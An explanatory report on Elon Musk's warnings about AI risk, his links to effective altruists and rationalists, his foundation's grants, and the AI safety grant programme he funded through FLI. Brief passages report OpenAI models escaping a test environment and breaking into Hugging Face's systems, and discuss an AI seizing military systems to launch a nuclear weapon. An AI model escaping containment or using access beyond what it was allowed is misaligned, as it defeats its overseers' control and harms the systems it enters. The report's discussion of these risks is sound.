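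Musk first pointed to the speed of progress. He said Google's program AlphaGo had gone in six to nine months from losing to fairly good Go players to beating world champions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero then beat it 100–0. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018), the festival's own account, adds that AlphaGo Zero had learned the game by playing against itself and was better than any human after 70 hours. "It scares the hell out of me," Musk said. But he also said that "narrow AI", meaning systems built for one kind of task, was "not a species-level risk", as Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* reports. He expected it to eliminate jobs and improve weapons, but thought only digital superintelligence threatened the species. AlphaGo was narrow AI, so in 2018 it was weak evidence for the danger that worried him. The general systems that came later are much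 better evidence of fast progress.

Musk's SXSW remarks most directly support the claim that AI is "less regulated" than nuclear weapons. Governments restrict who may build warheads, and in 2018 almost nothing restricted who could build an advanced AI. But a lack of rules can only add to an existing danger, so the argument works only if AI is also deadly or hard to control. Rules are also not a complete protection, since North Korea, Musk's example seven months earlier, had built its bomb despite them.

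Musk wanted "a public body that has insight and then oversight". Allison Duettmann, an AI safety researcher who ran a workshop at the same festival, thought that states and companies had too much to gain from advanced AI for anyone to stop them. She hoped the developers would coordinate with one another on safety.

A month later, in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Musk gave a different reason to fear AI. He said the first person to build a godlike superintelligence might end up ruling everyone as "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape" (quoted in Ducharme 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). The danger here is a human ruler whom nobody can remove. People could survive it, but it would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The AI in this scenario obeys its owner, so the remark does not support the "harder to control" meaning, which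 Musk stated most clearly in his 2014 demon story. The remark fits none of the four meanings well, because this danger is distinctive in that it might never end.

### From warnings to percentages, 2024–2026

At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, while he was raising money for his AI company, xAI, Musk gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports that he called it "a significant existential threat". In July 2026 he gave the same range to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* describes it as the chance of "annihilating humanity", which is much more definite than "goes bad".

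Musk's estimate didn't change in 21 months, although AI advanced enormously in that time. That suggests it is a rough way of saying "unlikely but serious" rather than the result of a calculation. It also has no time limit, so we can't use it to judge whether AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause a disaster. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 18% over 20 years, which is inside Musk's range, and about 63% over a century. His estimate does support the claim that AI is deadlier, since few people think that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

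Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, agreed in August 2026 that the odds of human extinction from AI were not zero, but she was wary of exact percentages, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk's mood about AI changed more than his estimate of its danger. When he presented xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). He still repeated his fears of extinction when he testified against OpenAI in 2026, until the judge ruled the subject outside the case (Axios, *The death of AI idealism*, 2026). But in the July interview with The Economist, he said the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all". MyJoyOnline reports that his "philosophical conclusion" was to "look on the bright side", because he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.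 In the same interview, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten (The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

In *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, published in The Business Times, The Economist's editors called it a paradox that one of the world's most power-hungry tycoons was eagerly helping to create a technology that he said would leave everyone, including him, powerless. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had gone further in February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He thought that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survived, so long as the AIs that replaced them were conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz called him an "unreliable narrator" whose timelines mean nothing, though he believed that many of Musk's opinions were sincere. That is a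 fair warning about Musk's ten-year forecast, but his fear of AI is easier to believe because he has voiced it since 2014, before he had an AI company to promote.

### "Dario is right", September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". "Dario is right," Musk wrote on X, and AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed too. Musk then reposted his tweet of August 2014 with the comment "12 years ago".

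The repost suggests that events had proved Musk right. They had begun to do so under one of the claim's four meanings, because OpenAI's models escaped from where the company meant to keep them, which no warhead has ever done. But nobody died at Hugging Face, and the incident is little evidence of whether an AI catastrophe is more likely or deadlier than a nuclear one.

It is also unclear how much of Amodei's plan Musk accepted. According to the Chinese site ifeng's *马斯克警告：AI控制军事系统发射核弹风险“太糟糕”* (2026), Amodei proposed independent supervision of AI development, regulation of the whole industry and a global agreement. Musk had asked for much less in July, when he told The Economist that rival companies should get a week or two of early access to each other's models, and that the government should step in only if a company ignored a problem others had found. His reason, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's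 *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026), was that people in government without deep technical understanding would find it "quite difficult" to judge what was safe to release.

Musk wanted a public body in 2018, whereas under the new plan his own company would be one of the judges. The plan has some merit, because competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a motive to publish them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, and a shared interest in keeping governments out. Musk's xAI was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, in which the other large American AI companies share information about threats.

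Musk repeated the proposal on 15 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. He thought even China might accept it, and he said Anthropic was more careful about safety than OpenAI, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka için korkutan uyarı!* He added that the two companies' models were so close in ability that neither could easily slow down without losing its lead.

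Someone at the summit asked how AI might threaten humanity. Musk answered that it would be bad if an AI took control of military systems and launched a nuclear weapon, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber also reported. Another speaker objected that those systems have no connection to the internet. Musk replied that they must still get software updates from time to time. He had a point, since the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, had got into an Iranian uranium plant that was also cut off from the internet. But an attacker who got into a launch system would still have to get past the officers and codes that stand between an order and a launch.

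In this scenario, AI is dangerous because it would make nuclear war more likely. The death toll would be that of a nuclear war, so AI would not be deadlier than the bombs.

A less dramatic worry is that AI could help cause a nuclear war without taking over. In May 2026 Amos Toh, a national security lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told The Intercept (2026) that existing AI models "are already pushing policymakers and militaries toward nuclear escalation". He meant that officers and officials might rely on bad advice from a machine. Specialists in nuclear weapons have had little part in the public argument over Musk's comparison, and the press has mostly quoted investors, technology executives and AI researchers in reply. That is a pity, because the people who know how launch orders work are best placed to say how far an AI could get towards launching a weapon.

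### Thermonuclear war and AI as separate threats, December 2026

Musk returned to the subject on the podcast *God Coded*, in an episode that Christian Today's *Were humans created in God's image?* dates to 1 December 2026. Asked how civilisation might decline or end, he named a huge natural disaster, global thermonuclear war and loss of control over AI, according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). He gave no percentage this time, but said the probability that a superintelligence would destroy all or most of humanity was "not zero".

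In the reported remarks he listed nuclear war and AI among three dangers, without the ranking he had insisted on in 2018, and drew the same conclusion from all of them. Humanity should settle other planets while its technology is at a peak, because the next chance might be thousands of years away, and it should store its knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case civilisation falls. This is close to the reasoning he reportedly gave Hassabis in 2012, and it works much better for nuclear war than for AI. A self-sufficient colony on Mars would probably survive a nuclear war on Earth, but a superintelligence that wanted people out of its way could follow them there.

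## What personal ties did Musk have with effective altruists and rationalists?

Musk took his argument about AI from Bostrom's circle, and over the next eight years he met many of its members. He advised their institutes, spoke at their conference and exchanged texts with one of EA's founders. For some months in 2021 and 2022, an effective altruist also helped him decide what to do with several billion dollars. This was the closest he came to being a funder on the scale of Dustin Moskovitz, but it led to almost nothing.

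### Adviser to two institutes

Musk was an adviser to both CSER and FLI. When he funded FLI's AI safety grants in January 2015, CSER (2015) announced the gift under a headline that began "CSER advisor Elon Musk". The Cambridge centre had no part in running the grants, but it had helped FLI organise the AI conference that Musk had just attended. Tallinn, who co-founded both institutes, had paid for that conference.

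The titles prove little about influence. CSER described no advice from Musk, and a famous name helps a new institute even if the person gives it little time. The titles do show that he was willing to lend his name to research on human extinction when few public figures would.

Musk kept up the connection for at least two more years. In January 2017 he sat on a panel with Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell and Hassabis at FLI's conference at Asilomar in California (*Superintelligence*, Sam Harris's website, 2017). Max Tegmark moderated. Being on the panel did not imply agreement with Bostrom, since it also included Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long expected superintelligence to turn out well for people.

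### EA Global at Google, 2015

HuffPost UK's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* announced that Musk would speak at EA Global's largest conference of 2015, held from 31 July to 2 August on a Google campus in Mountain View, California. More than 800 people applied and over 400 came, compared with 60 at the summit two years earlier, according to HuffPost's *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, an enthusiastic account by an attendee.

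Musk joined Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI for a panel on AI. He complained that researchers were racing towards superintelligence "without wondering what's going to happen if they succeed", and called AI the biggest existential risk he could see "by a fairly significant margin", much as he had at MIT the year before. Russell closed by saying that AI research should mean building systems that benefit people, just as medicine means healing them. MacAskill gave the closing keynote, and Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also attended. HuffPost's contributor thought that, despite the anticipation of Musk's appearance, the participants were most excited to meet one another.

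Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, enjoyed the weekend less. His article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, which NextBillion excerpted under the same title (2015), opens with an organiser telling the room twice that they were all trying to change the world. He worried that a movement full of white men from the technology industry was drifting away from fighting poverty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his claim that the movement's computer scientists had talked one another into believing that their field offered the surest way to save the world.

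Matthews made the case for fighting poverty to people at the conference. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints the usual answer, that there might be 10⁵² people in the future, so even a minute reduction in AI risk saves more lives than fighting poverty ever could. With that many people, improving humanity's odds by one part in 10³⁰ counts as saving 10²² lives, about a hundred billion times as many people as have ever lived. Matthews objected that this reasoning could defend just about anything. He was right about that version of the argument, since nobody can tell whether a donation improves the odds by one part in 10³⁰ or worsens them by as much.

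The Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that many members still considered global poverty the most pressing problem. Just before the AI panel, the audience heard Jacquelline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to development, education and renewable energy. The survey of effective altruists from the year before backs the Centre's claim, since far more of them supported work on poverty than on AI.

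According to HuffPost, Musk said that AI was advancing "much faster than people realized" and that the consequences could be dire. This was a worry about people now alive and did not depend on astronomical numbers, so a person could share it without accepting anything else that effective altruists believe. His reported remarks did not address poverty or how to compare one cause with another. He was speaking about a subject he had already funded, and many in the audience already agreed with him.

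### Igor Kurganov and the $5.7 billion

Over ten days in November 2021, Musk gave away more than five million Tesla shares, then worth $5.7 billion. For a year, the public did not know who had received them. When the gift became public in February 2022, Bloomberg (2022) reported that Musk had enlisted Igor Kurganov to keep in touch with grant recipients and consider their proposals. Kurganov was a professional poker player who had won more than $18 million. He had founded Raising for Effective Giving, which recommends cost-effective charities, with other players, and he advised the Forethought Foundation, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

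The fullest account of Musk's dealings with Kurganov comes from The Wall Street Journal, which Prater (2022) summarises in *Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune*. The two men talked late into the night about how Musk could give according to effective altruist principles. Musk gave Kurganov a job at his foundation and pledged him more than $5 billion to invest for charitable ends. He also wanted Kurganov to take over his entire fortune, about $230 billion at the time, and direct his giving. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, answered, "Elon, you can't." Kurganov never got control of the fortune, and he stopped advising Musk around the beginning of June 2022.

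If the Journal's account is accurate, Musk took effective altruism seriously for a while as a way to give, but that is hard to see in his grants. Bloomberg reported that almost all the recipients of his recent large gifts had dealt mainly with Kurganov, including the city of Brownsville, the schools near SpaceX's launch site in South Texas and a $100 million prize for removing carbon from the air. Part of the $10 million for Brownsville paid for murals. Alixandra Barasch, a marketing professor at New York University who has studied the movement, said that "murals don't do that much good" by the movement's standards. Kurganov may have been handling promises that Musk had made before he arrived, though.

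The $5.7 billion went to the Musk Foundation, according to a tax form that Fortune (2022) reported on that December. The form listed three directors (Musk, Birchall and Matilda Simon, who also works for the family office) and no employees, so it did not record Kurganov's job. Most of the money has not reached an operating charity. The foundation granted about $1.1 billion from 2010 to 2024 and nearly $400 million in 2025. Even if all of those grants had come from the 2021 gift, nearly three quarters of the gift would still be in the foundation, and Tesla's shares have risen since.

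Musk also had a tax motive, unrelated to Kurganov. He said he faced a tax bill of more than $11 billion. An American who gives shares to a foundation pays no capital-gains tax on them and can deduct their market value from taxable income.

The United Nations' World Food Programme was another possible recipient of a sum that size. Musk had offered that autumn to sell stock if the programme could show how $6 billion would end world hunger. Its head replied that the money would not end hunger but could keep 42 million people from starving, and supplied a plan. That works out to about $143 a person, and it is the kind of proposal that effective altruists specialize in evaluating. There is no public record that Musk gave the programme anything.

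### MacAskill's messages about Bankman-Fried

On 29 March 2022, while Kurganov was still advising Musk, MacAskill texted Musk after seeing his poll about free speech on Twitter. He wrote that his "collaborator" Sam Bankman-Fried had been thinking of buying the company and "making it better for the world". The exchange became public that September, in Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete his purchase. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) and Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) describe it, and Luu made a readable text of the scanned court exhibits.

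Musk replied, "Does he have huge amounts of money?" MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, and said he could easily contribute $1 billion to $3 billion and might reach $15 billion with financing. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, adding that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. He introduced the two men in a group chat, saying they shared an interest in games, the very long-run future and buying Twitter. He also sent Musk the announcement of the FTX Future Fund.

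These texts are the best evidence of direct contact between Musk and a founder of effective altruism. MacAskill did not explain who he was, so they had probably been in touch before. He evidently thought that a shared concern for the distant future would serve as a reference with Musk. Musk asked about money and accepted the introduction, but in the surviving messages he did not respond to the talk of the future. They may have exchanged more messages, because Luu notes that parts of some conversations are missing. Twitter's lawyers, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz (2022), had complained of "substantial gaps" in the texts Musk handed over.

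After a phone call with Musk, Bankman-Fried said he was no longer interested in putting new money into the Twitter deal. When Musk's banker raised Bankman-Fried's name again in late April, Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion in cash. Semafor reported that on 5 May Musk invited him to convert the $100 million of Twitter shares he already owned into a stake in the private company. FTX later listed Twitter shares among its assets, but Musk denied that he or Twitter had taken any investment from FTX or Bankman-Fried. In the court papers, Bankman-Fried appears among the investors Musk's bankers approached but not among the co-investors.

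After FTX collapsed in November, Musk said his "bullshit meter" had gone off when he first dealt with Bankman-Fried. Many people expressed such doubts only after the collapse, but the April text shows that Musk had at least questioned the money beforehand, unlike MacAskill, who had known Bankman-Fried for ten years.

### "A close match for my philosophy"

On 2 August 2022 Musk shared the announcement of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism. According to Daily Times, he wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The book was not yet on sale, so he had either seen an advance copy or was judging it by the announcement. A critic in the New Statesman (2022) was unsurprised that powerful people had taken up longtermism and thought it had little to offer anyone else.

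Musk said that the book matched his views, not that it had changed them. In 2012, five years before longtermism had a name, he had reportedly defended a colony on Mars as insurance against extinction. The philosopher Nicholas Evans argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Elon Musk on Board With ‘Effective Altruism’?* (2023) that SpaceX is the strongest reason to call Musk a longtermist, but he noted that some longtermists fear a corporate race into space because companies and armies might carve up the planets and rule them as tyrannies. Evans thought Musk fit effective altruism even less well. Musk defends self-driving cars as a way to save lives on the road, but there are many cheaper ways to do that, and he would not profit from alternatives such as better buses.

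### The Musk Foundation's grants

The Musk Foundation's website lists five priorities: renewable energy, space exploration, pediatric research, science education and safe AI. Musk has given it about $8 billion in Tesla stock since 2021, and it had $14.7 billion at the end of 2024. That year it made a record $474 million in grants. Avaz's *Mask je u 2024. donirao 474 miliona dolara*, a Bosnian report based on Forbes, lists the ten largest recipients, which received 93% of the grant money.

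| Recipient, 2024 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | $370 million | Musk's own school project in Texas |
| Fidelity Charitable | $35 million | An account for later gifts to recipients not yet named |
| Baylor Scott & White | $7.1 million | Texas hospitals |
| X Prize Foundation | $5.4 million | Prize for carbon removal |
| Windward School | $5 million | Los Angeles school that one of Musk's sons attended |
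| The Seton Fund | $5 million | Texas medical centres |
| Austin Habitat for Humanity | $5 million | Affordable housing |
| Digital Harbor Foundation | $3.2 million | Technology education for young people |
| University of Texas at Austin | $3.2 million | The university and its courses |
| St. Bernard Project | $2.4 million | Disaster relief |

None of the ten works on malaria, parasitic worms or cash for the very poor, the causes that GiveWell recommended in 2013. None is an AI safety group, although safe AI is one of the foundation's priorities. Effective altruists also favor neglected causes, and big Texan hospitals and universities have many other donors. The carbon prize comes closest to what effective altruists look for, because it pays for a result and could matter to the whole world.

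Birchall runs The Foundation, the school charity. It spent less than $1 million in its latest reported year and held nearly $780 million, according to Observer's *Why Tech’s Richest Founders Keep Their Billion-Dollar Foundations Offline* (2026). Texas records described its school as a licensed childcare programme for about ten pupils.

The pattern continued in 2025, when The Foundation received more than $310 million of the nearly $400 million that the Musk Foundation gave. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) also reports $9.4 million for a hospital charity and $5.9 million for an anti-poverty group in Memphis, where xAI has its main data centre. The Memphis grant pays for evaluating anti-poverty programmes, which effective altruists would approve of, but it looks as much like a gift to a city where Musk does business. A New York Times investigation summarised by Fortune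 (2024) had already found gifts in 2021 and 2022 that helped Musk's businesses, partners or family.

American law requires foundations like Musk's to pay out roughly 5% of their investments each year, or make up the difference the year after. Musk's foundation fell $41 million short in 2021 and $234 million short in 2022, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2024). The Economist's *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* reported a gap of about $400 million at the end of 2024. Five percent of its $14.7 billion is about $735 million, more than all the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025. Musk could therefore have become the field's largest donor by giving it only what the law requires his foundation to pay out.

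Musk has no staff working on grants. His foundation's three directors spend a combined 2.1 hours a week on it, by The Economist's count, while Coefficient Giving has 119 people working on grants. One recipient described the foundation's process as a phone call, a cheque and a report at the end of the year.

### What Musk has said since 2025

*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, August 2025) reported that Musk has said many of the rationalists' ideas align with his own. It also reported that he met the musician Grimes, his former partner, because both had made the same joke about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about an all-powerful AI that punishes everyone who did not help create it. The joke suggests some familiarity with rationalist lore, but by then the thought experiment had spread far beyond LessWrong.

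Musk's reported remarks on effective altruism itself are mostly older. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, from October 2026, still counts him among the billionaires who have publicly embraced and funded parts of the movement, but concedes that his giving as a whole fits it less well. His work in government fits it even less, since in 2025 he led the dismantling of America's foreign aid agency, which had paid for malaria control and HIV treatment in poor countries.

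Musk's recent comments are about charity in general. On a podcast in late 2025 he said it was easy to give money away for "the appearance of goodness" and much harder to achieve "the reality of goodness". GiveWell's founders had nearly the same complaint in 2007 and responded by studying which charities work, whereas Musk has mostly concluded that many do not. In June 2026, when someone on X accused MacKenzie Scott, who has given away more than $26 billion, of making the world worse, he replied "Sadly, yes." In August he agreed with the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong that many charities are "net negative".

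He has still hinted at a much larger gift. In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu challenged him to pledge his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036, since Musk had predicted that money would not matter by then. "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Musk answered, according to Mint's *After Elon Musk's ‘money won’t matter in 2036’ remark*. Acemoglu had asked that an impartial body first approve the charities as effective, a condition that an effective altruist might also have set. Musk gave no details and did not say whether he accepted the condition.

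## What did Musk's $10 million for AI safety research do?

Apart from his money for OpenAI, Elon Musk's largest known gift for AI safety was the $10 million he pledged to FLI in January 2015, five months after he compared AI with nuclear weapons. FLI used it to run the field's first academic grant competition, which funded 37 projects. The gift is unusually easy to judge because Open Philanthropy also contributed money and, two years later, published a frank account of what the grants had achieved.

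### Puerto Rico and the open letter

FLI was less than a year old when it gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It barred the press, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Until then, most people who built AI had said little about the fears of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

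The conference programme, published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), began with discussions of jobs and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Musk spoke late on Sunday in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion might follow if an AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, since each version would be better at building the next. Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman also spoke in the session, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. FLI later posted slides from the other three speakers but none from Musk.

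Toby Ord, Nate Soares and Luke Muehlhauser were there too. In *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, the LessWrong member who shared the slides was pleased to see so many of the site's familiar names next to famous ones, and predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, thought the meeting had led many prominent people to take the subject more seriously.

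FLI showed the participants an open letter and published it on 12 January. Its four paragraphs praised what AI might do against disease and poverty and asked for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Max Tegmark wanted a text that could be signed both by people who thought superintelligence might end humanity and by people who were tired of reading about it in the press. Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed, as did DeepMind's founders, Stephen Hawking and Musk. Because the letter was so mild, a signature is poor evidence that a researcher shared Musk's fears.

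Musk announced his gift three days later. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and reports that he agreed with them. FLI also credits the letter with moving him to give. Musk had been describing the danger in public for months, so the letter can't have convinced him of it. More likely, it showed him that there were respectable scientists he could fund.

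### How FLI chose the projects

FLI set aside $6 million of the gift for a first round of grants, which would not fund work that simply made AI more capable. Vanian (2015) reports in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* that Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who helped FLI run the competition, compared capability and safety research to two jobs at a nuclear power plant. One engineer makes the reactor more efficient, and another makes sure it doesn't blow up.

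Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published the grant terms. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $500,000. FLI would favour research that might keep AI safe even if it became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could study such advanced AI directly, or choose a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards that goal. The second option let ordinary computer scientists apply, but it also made it easy to describe existing work as safety research.

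By the 1 March deadline, about 300 teams had asked for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. A review panel chose about one in eight of the original applicants in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If a one-year project took $100,000 of the first year's money, FLI would have $100,000 in each of the next two years with no project to spend it on. It could use the whole $6 million only if every project lasted three years.

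Open Philanthropy helped solve this. It had made AI a priority that March, and it saw the competition as the first set of grants meant to bring mainstream academics into the field. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, read the applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it later gave $1,186,000. This covered all the proposals the panel thought strongest and left money for shorter projects. Lempel also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects so that they could draw on Musk's money.

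Open Philanthropy also hoped that offering money would give it a say in the process, and it did. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believes none of the ten would have advanced without him, though it isn't certain.

FLI's partnership with Open Philanthropy had some strains. FLI wanted honest help in judging the proposals, but it also wanted money, so it had a reason to make them sound good. When Lempel's team read the first-round applications, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's summary had suggested.

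A more serious problem was the size of the grants. FLI had advertised awards of $100,000 and up, but it told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering dropping out because the application was long and the grants were modest. They stayed, but some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, is the method behind all of today's leading AI systems.

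### Who got the money

The grants funded very different projects. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted AI systems to recognize situations their designers had not foreseen and ask a human for help. Owain Evans planned to infer what people value from their choices, allowing for procrastination and mistakes. Heather Roff studied what "meaningful human control" of weapons would require. At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein built simplified mathematical models of an AI that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct it.

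The largest grant was $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a research centre run by Bostrom's institute at Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of AI smarter than humans. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive, and was enough to pay one part-time researcher for a year.

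By Open Philanthropy's count, eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, where Musk's argument about AI was already familiar. The rationalists' training centre, CFAR, received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers. Another $88,050 went to CFAR's summer programme, SPARC, through Jacob Steinhardt, who also advised Open Philanthropy.

The funders and recipients also knew one another well. GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy, listed the connections. Dewey came from the institute that won the largest grant, and he was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead. Beckstead took part in Open Philanthropy's decision and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. Soares, who ran MIRI, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell judged that the panel had favoured neither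 mainstream academics nor the existing safety groups. Its staff were hardly neutral, but most of the grants did go to people outside their circle, which supports that judgment.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million in grants in July 2015, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. If the lower figure is right, Musk funded about $5.3 million of this first round, a little over half of his pledge. FLI planned to reserve $4 million for the areas that later looked most promising.

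### What Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes the projects after a year and a half. Dewey was by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, so he was judging a competition he had helped to run. FLI's staff read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations.

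FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. That is little more than one paper per project, and a workshop counted even if a grant recipient had only taken part. Open Philanthropy used the numbers as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety, and they can't show much more than that.

Its judgement of the projects is more useful, though Dewey had not studied them in depth and had little confidence in his ratings.

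| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Worth considering for its own funding, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them itself |
| Effective altruist people and groups | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
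| CFAR and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable, and it later funded both itself |

These add up to 29 at most, so at least eight projects got no verdict. Still, it is fairly clear that the grants to effective altruists made the least difference, because the recipients already cared about the subject and would probably have found a way to work on it. Musk's money seems to have done the most good when it went to people outside the movement.

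Open Philanthropy also contributed to the competition, and about eight of the 37 projects appeared to depend on its money because they were below the cut-off when it decided to give. In 2015 it thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded them otherwise, but by 2017 it thought FLI might have funded some of them by making other grants smaller. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel believed the results justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

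Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that scientists would relabel their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. The terms of the competition encouraged this. The small grants may have made it worse, because a professor can't start a new line of research with so little money but can add a paragraph about safety to an existing project. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

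Any wider effects are even harder to trace. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, added language similar to FLI's to one of its calls for proposals after Stuart Russell argued for it. One of its officials had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, which came out before Musk's donation. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy thought there might be a link but had no specific evidence of one. It also thought press articles about AI risk had become more accurate and sympathetic, but didn't know how much the grants had contributed.

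Open Philanthropy concluded that its own money had probably added little to these wider effects, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. That reasoning doesn't apply to Musk, the only other funder. Without him there would have been no competition in 2015, though Open Philanthropy might have run one of its own later. The evidence suggests at most that Musk's gift created perhaps a dozen promising academic projects and made AI safety look more like a normal research subject. Papers and workshops can't show whether any of this made AI safer. GiveWell had warned in 2015 that the biggest risk was that the research would turn out not to be useful.

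### Musk, FLI and the pause letter

Musk's foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, and he was still one of its advisers at the end of 2022, according to *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). But he was no longer its largest donor. Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 was nearly fifty times as large as Musk's $10 million pledge and the $4 million combined.

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, FLI published another open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others had signed by 29 March, and the count later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) quotes the letter's line that decisions about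 AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a group that includes Musk.

FLI's staff, not Musk, drafted the letter, with advice from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

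Musk's name still shaped how people received the letter. Reuters named him in the headline of *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), a story about four researchers who objected to the letter's use of their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google, thought it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Other critics accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of harms AI was already causing, such as racist and sexist bias.

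FLI answered that the computing power used to train a model is a good measure of how powerful it is, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This is reasonable, but the labs would have needed a specific number, and FLI did not propose one. FLI replied to concerns about present harms by saying it had supported rules against them too.

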